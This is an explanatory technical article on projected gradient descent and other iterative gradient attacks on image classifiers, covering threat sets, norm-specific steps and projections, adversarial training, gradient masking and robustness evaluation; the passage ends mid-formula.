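# Projected gradient descent and other iterative gradient attacks on classifiers

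## The problem these attacks solve

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within an agreed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. An iterative gradient attack finds such inputs by changing an image in many small steps, each in a direction that increases the classifier's error, while keeping the result within the limit. The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). Researchers use it to measure how robust a classifier is and to generate training data that makes a classifier more robust.

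Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013, and the problem is still open. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even robustness to small, bounded changes is largely unsolved. In April 2026, the top entry for small color photographs on the public leaderboard RobustBench classified 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly, and 73.71% when an attacker could alter them.

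### Logits, losses and two gradients

A classifier with $C$ classes takes an input $x$, here an image written as a list of $d$ numbers, and returns $C$ raw scores $z = f_\theta(x)$, one per class. These scores are the logits, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities,

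$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i}},$$

so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A loss $L$ then measures how badly the output fits the true label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when the true class has a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

The loss depends on both the weights and the image, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, adjusting them to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, to change the pixels so that the loss rises. Each entry of $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. Backpropagation computes both gradients, and for an attack it carries the calculation back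 to the image.

Computing $\nabla_x L$ requires the model's weights, so these attacks assume the attacker has them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge. Complete knowledge of the model and its parameters is called white-box access. They justify assuming it with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. The attacker's goal is usually to make the classifier predict any wrong class, though a targeted attacker wants a particular one.

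### The threat set

The attacker's capabilities come down to a set of permitted inputs. For an original image $x$ with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the threat set is

$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d \;:\; \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The changed image must lie within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and every pixel must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write these two conditions as the intersection of the set of allowed changes and the set of valid inputs. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, a pixel at 0.99 can drop to 0.96 but can rise only to 1.

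The subscript $p$ selects the measure of distance. Writing $\delta = x' - x$ for the change, the three common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

A change of $(0.03, -0.01, 0.02)$ to three pixels has an L∞ norm of 0.03, an L2 norm of about 0.037 and an L1 norm of 0.06. An L∞ limit of $\varepsilon$ lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. Under an L2 or L1 limit, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

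Most published results use a few datasets and a few values of $\varepsilon$. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32×32 color photographs in ten classes, and its usual L∞ limit is 8/255, or eight of the 256 levels that image files normally use for each pixel value, up or down. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual limit is 4/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both values for its benchmark, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) still uses the ImageNet one. MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, has a far looser limit of 0.3. Its pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can read the digits through heavy distortion. A limit above 0.5 would let an attacker turn any image a uniform gray, which no classifier could label correctly.

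A limit in one norm can't be converted into an equivalent limit in another. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74 and an L1 length of about 96. *Mind the box* (2021) lists the customary limits in those norms, alongside the L∞ limit, as 0.5 and 12. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and its $\varepsilon$.

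The values of $\varepsilon$ are supposed to be small enough that the true label never changes inside the threat set. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a bound, and Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, and that a precise limit makes results comparable.

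### The inner maximization

What the attacker wants to know is a yes-or-no matter: does $S(x)$ contain a point that the classifier gets wrong? One could write this as maximizing a loss that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. But that loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, describe the standard way out, which is to maximize a surrogate loss, a function with usable gradients that tends to be high when the answer is wrong. The attack then becomes the problem

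$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y).$$

A surrogate loss such as cross-entropy can be higher at a point the classifier gets right than at one it gets wrong. Suppose there are ten classes. At one point, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.30 and splits the rest equally among the other nine, so its answer is right and the cross-entropy is 1.20. At another point, it gives the true class 0.45 and a rival class 0.50, so its answer is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that climbs toward the first point raises the loss without causing a misclassification, which is one reason the choice of surrogate matters.

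For most networks, the surrogate is also a complicated function of the image, with many separate peaks. We begin with the case where the maximum is easy to find.

### The best single step

Close to $x$, the loss is nearly a linear function of the change:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L.$$

Suppose this were exact, and take the L∞ limit. The attacker must maximize $g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_d\delta_d$ with every $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. Nothing ties one pixel to another, so the attacker can settle each term alone: raise the pixel by $\varepsilon$ if its gradient is positive, and lower it by $\varepsilon$ if its gradient is negative. Each term then contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$, the most it can. The result is

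$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),$$

and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. A pixel that would leave the range from 0 to 1 stops at the boundary, and the move remains the best one available, since the range also applies to each pixel separately. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It ignores how large each gradient entry is and keeps only the signs.

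The formula also explains how invisible changes can have such a large effect. If the average size of a gradient entry is $m$ and there are $n$ pixel values, the gain is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixel values even though each one still changes by at most $\varepsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the gain is about 0.96. If coin flips replaced the gradient's signs, the gain would average zero and, with gradient entries of equal size, would typically be about 0.017 in either direction. This is about 55 times smaller, which is why random noise of the same size does little harm.

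For logistic regression, a two-class model whose output depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels, FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly, because it pushes that sum as far as the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A neural network is only roughly linear, but the same step at the same $\varepsilon$ still made one misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test set.

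The approximation becomes less accurate further from the original image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites ImageNet experiments by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues in which FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for every $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Making $\varepsilon$ sixteen times larger helped the attacker very little, as one would expect if the gradient at the starting image is a poor guide to the loss farther away. PGD takes repeated smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

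### The same problem inside training

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on FGSM examples, generating new ones against the network as it changed. The error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this practice, adversarial training, into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right].$$

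The maximum inside the brackets is the attack on one image. The expectation averages over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the loss low after the attack. In practice, each round of training attacks a batch of images with the current weights held fixed, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images.

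This step may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst-case image changes when the weights do. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the weight gradient at a true maximizer gives a direction that lowers this loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to their work, because their networks are not smooth and their attack finds only approximate maximizers. In their experiments, however, the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, FGSM cut the accuracy of an ordinary network from 99.2% to 6.4%, but that of the adversarially trained network only from 98.8% to 95.6%. Their strongest PGD run reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 89.3%.

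### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Those last two percentages describe the same network at the same $\varepsilon$, so at most one of them can be its robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right at every point of their threat sets. It depends on the model and the threat set, not on the attack used. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats it as one point on a curve over all values of $\varepsilon$, which never rises as the threat set grows.

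Nobody can check every point. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard for norm-bounded changes even in single-layer networks, so in practice no known method handles all large cases in reasonable time. Random sampling can't replace it because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

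Researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, because anyone can check that the altered image lies in the threat set and that the classifier gets it wrong. When an attack fails, the classifier may still be vulnerable, because a different loss, starting point or number of steps might have succeeded.

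Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 images and gets 10 wrong without any attack. These count as failures because each image's threat set includes the original image. An attack then breaks 35 more but misses another 5 that could be broken. The measured robust accuracy is 55%, while the true value is 50%. Missed images can only raise the measured figure, so it is an upper bound on the true value, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli also point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

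For small networks the size of the error is known. Tjeng and colleagues rewrote the question as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimization problem that a solver can settle exactly given enough time, and compared the answers with PGD's. These are the results for one MNIST architecture, trained separately for each limit:

| L∞ limit ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Overestimate (points) |
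|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD was most likely to miss images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the threat set. The overestimate at 0.4 is large, but it was measured on specific networks with one configuration of PGD, and the figures do not apply to other models.

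Robust accuracy can't be computed exactly for most larger networks. The alternative is to certify images by proving that no point in the threat set fools the model on a given image. The share of images certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both bounds for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under an L2 limit of 32/255. The network still classified 63.5% of the images correctly under PGD, which is the upper bound, and the paper's best method certified 49%, so the true value is between the two. Croce and colleagues expect it to be nearer the attack's figure in most such cases, because certificates often underestimate robustness badly.

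Upper bounds make attacks easy to compare, because on the same model and images the lower figure is always closer to the model's true robust accuracy. One of the ImageNet classifiers in the study by Reznik and colleagues had 71.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD, lowered it to 42.2%. AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the MeanSparse model ranked first with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, until an attack better suited to the model lowered the figure to 73.10% and moved the model to second place.

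## From one gradient step to many

FGSM's single step is the best one only if each gradient entry keeps its sign all the way to the edge of the threat set. In a neural network, the signs often change because the effect of one pixel on the loss depends on the values of the others. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can change direction when the signs do.

### A two-pixel example

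Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to two pixels, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

$$f(a,b) = a + b(0.6 - 2a).$$

Its gradient is $(1-2b,\; 0.6-2a)$, which equals $(1, 0.6)$ at the original image, $(0,0)$. Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full amount and produces $(1,1)$. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.6 there, but the actual loss is −0.4, below its starting value of 0. The approximation leaves out the interaction between the two pixels, so it misses that raising $b$ lowers the loss once $a$ passes 0.3.

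The attack now moves each pixel by only 0.2 at a time, following the sign of the current gradient and stopping any pixel that reaches its limit.

| Steps taken | $(a, b)$ | Loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.6) |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.24 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.32 | (0.2, −0.2) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.48 | (0.6, −0.6) |
| 4 | (0.8, 0) | 0.80 | (1, −1) |
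| 5 | (1, −0.2) | 1.28 | (1.4, −1.4) |
| 6 | (1, −0.4) | 1.56 | (1.8, −1.4) |
| 7 | (1, −0.6) | 1.84 | (2.2, −1.4) |
| 8 | (1, −0.8) | 2.12 | (2.6, −1.4) |
| 9 | (1, −1) | 2.40 | (3, −1.4) |

The first two steps follow the same path as FGSM. At $(0.4, 0.4)$ the second gradient entry has turned negative, so $b$ reverses. After five steps $a$ has reached its limit and stays there, while $b$ keeps falling. The attack ends at $(1,-1)$, where the loss is 2.4, the highest in the square. The square also has a lower peak of 1.6 at $(-1,1)$, and a run that began near it would end there, which is one reason to try several starting points.

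### Gradient attacks before FGSM

Iterative attacks are older than FGSM. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004, and credits Szegedy's group and Biggio, Corona and colleagues with independently applying gradient optimization to the problem in 2013. Biggio's group first presented its paper, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), that same year.

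Their classifiers sorted inputs into legitimate and malicious ones by a score $g(x)$, which was positive for malicious inputs. The attacker starts from a malicious input $x^0$ and tries to make the score as low as possible without moving further than $d_{\max}$ from it. Each round of the attack has two parts:

1. Move a fixed distance in the direction that lowers $g$ fastest.
2. If the new point is further than $d_{\max}$ from $x^0$, project it back to the boundary.

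The attack stops when the score no longer improves. It is designed to push inputs well past $g = 0$ because a defender could adjust the threshold slightly and catch inputs that barely cross the boundary.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on PDF malware detectors that counted how often certain keywords occurred. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the counts with a threshold. Neural networks looked much more robust, but this was because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a second term to the attack's objective that pulled the input toward typical legitimate files, the attack had a direction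 to follow again and the networks proved easier to evade.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, turned FGSM into an iterative attack by repeating it with small steps. They called this the basic iterative method, or BIM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{\, x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y)) \,\big\}.$$

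The clip operation keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and within the 0 to 255 pixel scale used.

They set the step size $\alpha$ to 1, so each pixel changes by one level per step, and the number of steps to $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\; 1.25\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 8$, the two expressions give 12 and 10, so the attack takes 10 steps. This heuristic allows enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of the threat set while limiting the compute needed for large experiments.

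At $\varepsilon = 8$, eight steps of size 1 are enough to reach the edge if the gradient never changes sign, so the rule leaves only two spare steps. In the two-pixel example, the limit is five steps from the start, so the same rule would allow about six. The attack would then stop early, at a loss of 1.56 instead of 2.4, because $b$ moves in the wrong direction for its first two steps.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Google's Inception v3 classifier. BIM fooled it more often than FGSM for every $\varepsilon$ below 48. FGSM pushed accuracy close to zero at $\varepsilon = 128$, but the changes were so large that people couldn't recognize the images.

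### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues put the same loop in more general terms a year later. For an L∞ limit it runs as follows:

```
input: image x, true label y, threat set S(x), step size α, number of steps T

x_0 ← a random point in S(x)
for t = 0, 1, ..., T − 1:
    g ← gradient of L(f(x_t), y) with respect to x_t
    u ← x_t + α · sign(g)
    x_{t+1} ← the point of S(x) nearest to u
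return x_T
```

PGD usually starts at a random point in the threat set, whereas BIM starts at the original image. PGD also ends each step with a projection, which works for any threat set in which one can find the nearest point. BIM's clipping works only for an L∞ limit. Under that limit, projection and clipping are the same operation, because the nearest permitted value can be found for each pixel separately, so the two attacks differ only in where they start. Other norms need a different projection. They usually also need a different step, because the sign of the gradient is the best direction only for L∞.

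Researchers use these names loosely. Mądry and colleagues describe repeated FGSM as essentially PGD, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) does the same for an attack without a random start. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) runs BIM as PGD with an L∞ limit and no random start. The paper nevertheless gives projection as the main difference between the two, but BIM also uses projection. The documentation of another library, *Foolbox* (2017), lists an "iterative gradient attack" that follows the raw gradient instead of its sign. A result labeled "PGD" is therefore hard to interpret without the norm, the starting point, the step size and the number of steps. Many papers put the number of steps in the name, so PGD-10 means ten steps. Carlini and colleagues consider BIM and PGD so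 similar that testing a model with both adds little, and they recommend pairing one of them with a different kind of attack.

The word "descent" is confusing for an attack that climbs. Optimization theory usually states problems as minimizations, and projected gradient descent is its standard method for minimizing a function within a set of permitted points. Maximizing $L$ is the same as minimizing $-L$, and a descent step on $-L$ is

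$$x - \alpha\nabla_x(-L) = x + \alpha\nabla_x L,$$

which is an ascent step on $L$. The attack by Biggio and colleagues was a descent in the plain sense, because it lowered the score $g$.

The extra steps make the attack stronger even against a model trained on multi-step examples. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on seven-step PGD examples with an L∞ limit of 8/255. It classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points.

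### Aiming for the least likely class

BIM raises the loss for the true class and leaves open which wrong class wins. On MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the classes are quite distinct, any error is a substantial one. Many ImageNet classes are nearly alike, and Kurakin and colleagues found that an attack could succeed there just by turning one breed of sled dog into another. To get more interesting mistakes, they introduced the iterative least-likely-class method. The attacker looks up the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image, $y_{LL}$, and steps toward it:

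$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{\, x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y_{LL})) \,\big\}.$$

The minus sign is there because the attack lowers the loss for the target class. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the classifier label a dog as an airplane. A one-step version uses a step of size $\varepsilon$ in the same direction.

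The iterative least-likely-class method turned out to be a much stronger attack than BIM, even though its goal sounds harder to reach than an arbitrary mistake. With the same step size and number of steps, BIM reduced the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 at $\varepsilon = 16$ to 25.9%, while the least-likely-class method reduced it to 0.7%. Nearly all the images that the model still classified correctly under BIM therefore had adversarial examples within the limit that BIM failed to find.

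### Training on one step, testing on many

Those figures come from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the first attempt to apply adversarial training to a dataset as large as ImageNet. They trained an Inception v3 model on batches of 32 images and replaced half of each batch with one-step least-likely-class examples. They drew a new $\varepsilon$ of up to 16 for every image, because a model trained at a single $\varepsilon$ became robust only at that value. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than a point, from 78.4% to 77.6%. These are the results under attack:

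| Attack at ε = 16 | Ordinary model | Model trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The training nearly solved the problem in the first row but brought almost no gain in the other two, and under BIM the trained model did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

Tramèr and colleagues explained the gap by examining the same trained model. Training against a one-step attack can lower the loss in two ways. The network can become robust throughout the threat set, or it can bend its loss surface near each image so that the gradient there no longer points to the high-loss regions further away. The training loss is low in both cases. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, and their measurements point to it:

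- They took the loss reached by an iterative attack as the best estimate of the maximum. On the ordinary model the one-step attack reached 19% of it on average, and on the trained model only 7%.
- The gradient had not vanished. Its average length was 0.17 on the trained model and 0.10 on the ordinary one, so the surface near the images was sharply curved, not flat.
- One-step examples computed on a different network, Inception v4, fooled the trained model 36.3% of the time. Examples computed from its own gradient fooled it only 26.6% of the time.
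- Moving to a random point halfway to the limit before taking the single gradient step raised that 26.6% to 64.8%. On the ordinary model the same change raised the error rate only from 69.6% to 80.0%.

The third result is especially informative because an attacker with full access to a model should do better than one who has to use another model's gradient. The fourth shows that the gradients were misleading near the original images.

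Training on multi-step examples is the obvious remedy. Kurakin and colleagues tried it on ImageNet but gained no robustness, and they suggested that much larger models might be necessary. A year later, Mądry and colleagues succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their results partly support the suggestion about model size, since small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, while larger ones became robust. But their datasets were far simpler than ImageNet, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of size.

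### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a model on FGSM examples. Attacking this model with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 8$ raised its accuracy, from 76.6% on unaltered images to 88.7% on the altered ones.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes to an image carries information about that label. Suppose a network's gradient is always positive along the top row of pixels for cats and negative there for dogs. FGSM then brightens the top row in every cat image and darkens it in every dog image, and during training the network can learn to infer the label from that row. For this to work, the loss must rise along the FGSM direction and then fall before the step ends. The two-pixel loss does this along the diagonal, where it climbs to 0.32 at $(0.4, 0.4)$ and then drops to −0.4 at $(1,1)$.

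By their definition, a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies the example made with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding example made without it. Two comparisons support the explanation. A model trained and tested on one-step least-likely-class examples, which don't use the true label, scored higher on unaltered images (77.3%) than on adversarial ones at $\varepsilon = 8$ (73.4%), as is normal. Label leaking also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to recognize. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly argues that one-step training in general restricts the attack to too few directions. Its evidence is mixed, however, since PGD's changes to images of the same class resembled one another more than FGSM's did.

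The researchers advised against using the true label in one-step tests and suggested the model's predicted label instead. Nicolae and colleagues give users of their library the same advice. With the predicted label, the altered image carries no information about the true label beyond the model's prediction for the original image. The attack may still correct an image that the model had misclassified, but robust accuracy counts that image as a failure anyway. Changing the label doesn't make the attack stronger, though. The model whose accuracy fell to 1.5% under the iterative attack was not robust even though it had no label leaking, since the attacks used in its training didn't use true labels.

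### One-step evaluation today

Robustness researchers have since abandoned one-step evaluation. Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2019 that FGSM was meant to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, and that no evaluation should rely on it alone. They added that if an iterative attack does no better than a single-step one, something is probably wrong with the evaluation. NIST describes a history of defenses that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

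One-step training is still used because it takes much less computation than PGD training. PGD training is the de facto standard according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), but it repeats a multi-step attack for every batch, and many researchers are looking for a one-step method that matches it. Their main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting, a sudden version of the ImageNet failure. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness to PGD dropping to 0% within a few epochs, or passes through the training data, while robustness to FGSM rapidly rises.

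*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records such a collapse in a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, but testing with FGSM did not reveal the drop. A weak iterative attack with three steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting point, also missed it. Measured accuracy under that attack rose to 86% while the real robustness disappeared. Using more than one step is therefore not enough to make a test reliable.

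FGSM is still used as a test outside the specialist literature. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the primary gradient-based measure of robustness and also trains the models it treats as hardened on FGSM examples. Those models resist FGSM better than the undefended ones, as the ImageNet model of 2016 did, but this could be because they are robust or because their gradients are masked.

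## How the choice of norm sets the step and the projection

Under an L∞ limit, each iteration of PGD steps along the sign of the gradient and then clips the result. Each of these two operations is the exact solution to a small optimization problem. Solving the same problems under L2 and L1 limits gives different operations, and the L1 versions make a surprisingly weak attack.

### The steepest step

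Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the current point. A small move $v$ raises the loss by about $g^\top v$. The steepest-ascent step of size $\alpha$ is the move that makes this gain as large as possible, among all moves of at most that size in the chosen norm:

$$v^* = \arg\max_{\|v\|_p \le \alpha} g^\top v.$$

The gain it achieves is $\alpha\|g\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|g\|_*$ is the largest value of $g^\top v$ over all $v$ with a norm of at most 1. Each of the three common norms has a short solution:

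- Under L∞, the step is the FGSM step with $\alpha$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The gain is $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so the dual of L∞ is L1.
- Under L2, the gain is the length of $g$ times the length of $v$ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when $v$ points along $g$, so the step is the gradient divided by its length and multiplied by $\alpha$. L2 is its own dual.
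- Under L1, the coordinates share one budget. Spending a unit of it on coordinate $i$ raises the loss by $|g_i|$, so the best choice is to spend everything on the coordinate with the largest gradient. The dual of L1 is L∞.

For the gradient $(3, -1, 0.5)$, the steps are:

| Norm | Steepest step | Value for this gradient | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $\alpha(1, -1, 1)$ | $4.5\alpha$ |
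| L2 | $\alpha g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | $\alpha(0.94, -0.31, 0.16)$ | $3.2\alpha$ |
| L1 | $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)$ on the largest coordinate $j$ | $\alpha(1, 0, 0)$ | $3\alpha$ |

The L∞ gain is the largest only because an L∞ step of size $\alpha$ permits more total change. Within one norm, using the wrong step reduces the gain. Under an L∞ limit, moving along the gradient until the largest coordinate has changed by $\alpha$ gains $3.4\alpha$ instead of $4.5\alpha$. Under an L2 limit, a sign step shortened to length $\alpha$ gains $2.6\alpha$ instead of $3.2\alpha$.

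The three solutions belong to one family. For any $p$ above 1, the size of each coordinate's move is proportional to $|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$. At $p = 2$ the exponent is 1, so the step is proportional to the gradient. As $p$ grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the moves become equal in size. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the step concentrates on the coordinate where $|g_i|$ is largest. At $p = 1.5$ the example gradient gives a step of $\alpha(0.97, -0.11, 0.03)$, which is close to the L1 step.

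Textbook projected gradient descent adds $\alpha g$ instead of a normalized step, so its moves shrink when the gradient does. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out that the attack known as PGD is really steepest descent with respect to the L∞ norm. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes sign-based methods for training weights in the same way.

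### Projecting onto the norm ball

The projection finds the permitted point nearest in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the limit. Ignoring the pixel range for now, let $v = u - x$ be the total change from the original image after the step.

The L∞ projection clips each coordinate of $v$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The L2 projection multiplies $v$ by $\varepsilon/\|v\|_2$ if its length exceeds $\varepsilon$, which shortens it without changing its direction.

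For L1, shrinking $v$ proportionally would satisfy the limit but would not give the nearest point. The projection instead subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from the size of every coordinate and sets to zero any coordinate smaller than $\lambda$:

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(v_i)\max(|v_i| - \lambda,\, 0).$$

Projection onto the L1 ball is done by soft-thresholding. Trimming any nonzero coordinate by a small amount lowers the L1 norm equally, but it adds more to the squared distance if the projection has already trimmed that coordinate a lot. The closest point in the ball therefore trims every coordinate that stays nonzero by the same amount.

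The first step in finding $\lambda$ is to sort the coordinates by absolute value. If only the $k$ largest stay nonzero, then $\lambda = (S_k - \varepsilon)/k$, where $S_k$ is the sum of their absolute values. The correct $k$ is the largest one for which the $k$-th absolute value exceeds this $\lambda$. For example, let $v = (0.9, -0.5, 0.1)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. With $k = 3$, $\lambda$ would be 0.17, which is more than the third coordinate. With $k = 2$, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the projection is $(0.7, -0.3, 0)$. This point is 0.30 from $v$, while the proportionally shrunk point is 0.34 away. Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows as $d \log d$ for $d$ pixel values.

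### Adding the pixel range

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that under L∞, a single clip is the exact projection for the perturbation limit and the pixel range together.

Under L2, shortening the change to fit within $\varepsilon$ and then clipping the pixels to their valid range always gives a point in the threat set, but not always the nearest one. The point stays in the set because the original pixels are in the valid range, so clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value. Suppose the original pixels are $(1, 0.4)$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and a step leads to $(1.6, 1.2)$. The total change is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with length 1, so shortening gives $(0.3, 0.4)$. The first pixel is already white, so clipping reduces the change to $(0, 0.4)$, whose length is 0.4 when 0.5 is allowed. The exact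 projection gives a change of $(0, 0.5)$. It scales the total change by a larger factor, chosen so that the length equals $\varepsilon$ after clipping.

The loss is much greater under L1, because the usual limits allow much larger changes to single pixels. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets a value move by 0.03, and an L2 limit of 0.5 lets it move by at most 0.5. An L1 limit of 12 can turn twelve values from black to white, so attacks constantly reach the ends of the pixel range. For example, suppose the original pixels are $(0.9, 0.5, 0.5)$, the L1 limit is 1, and the step produces a change of $(1.2, 0.4, 0.2)$. Soft-thresholding gives $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves $(0.1, 0.1, 0)$, which uses 0.2 of the limit. The projection removed most of the useful changes to make room for a change to the first pixel that the pixel range did not allow.

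The exact projection applies the pixel limits while choosing the threshold. If $r_i$ is the room that pixel $i$ has in the direction of its change, then

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(v_i)\max\big(0,\; \min(|v_i| - \lambda,\; r_i)\big),$$

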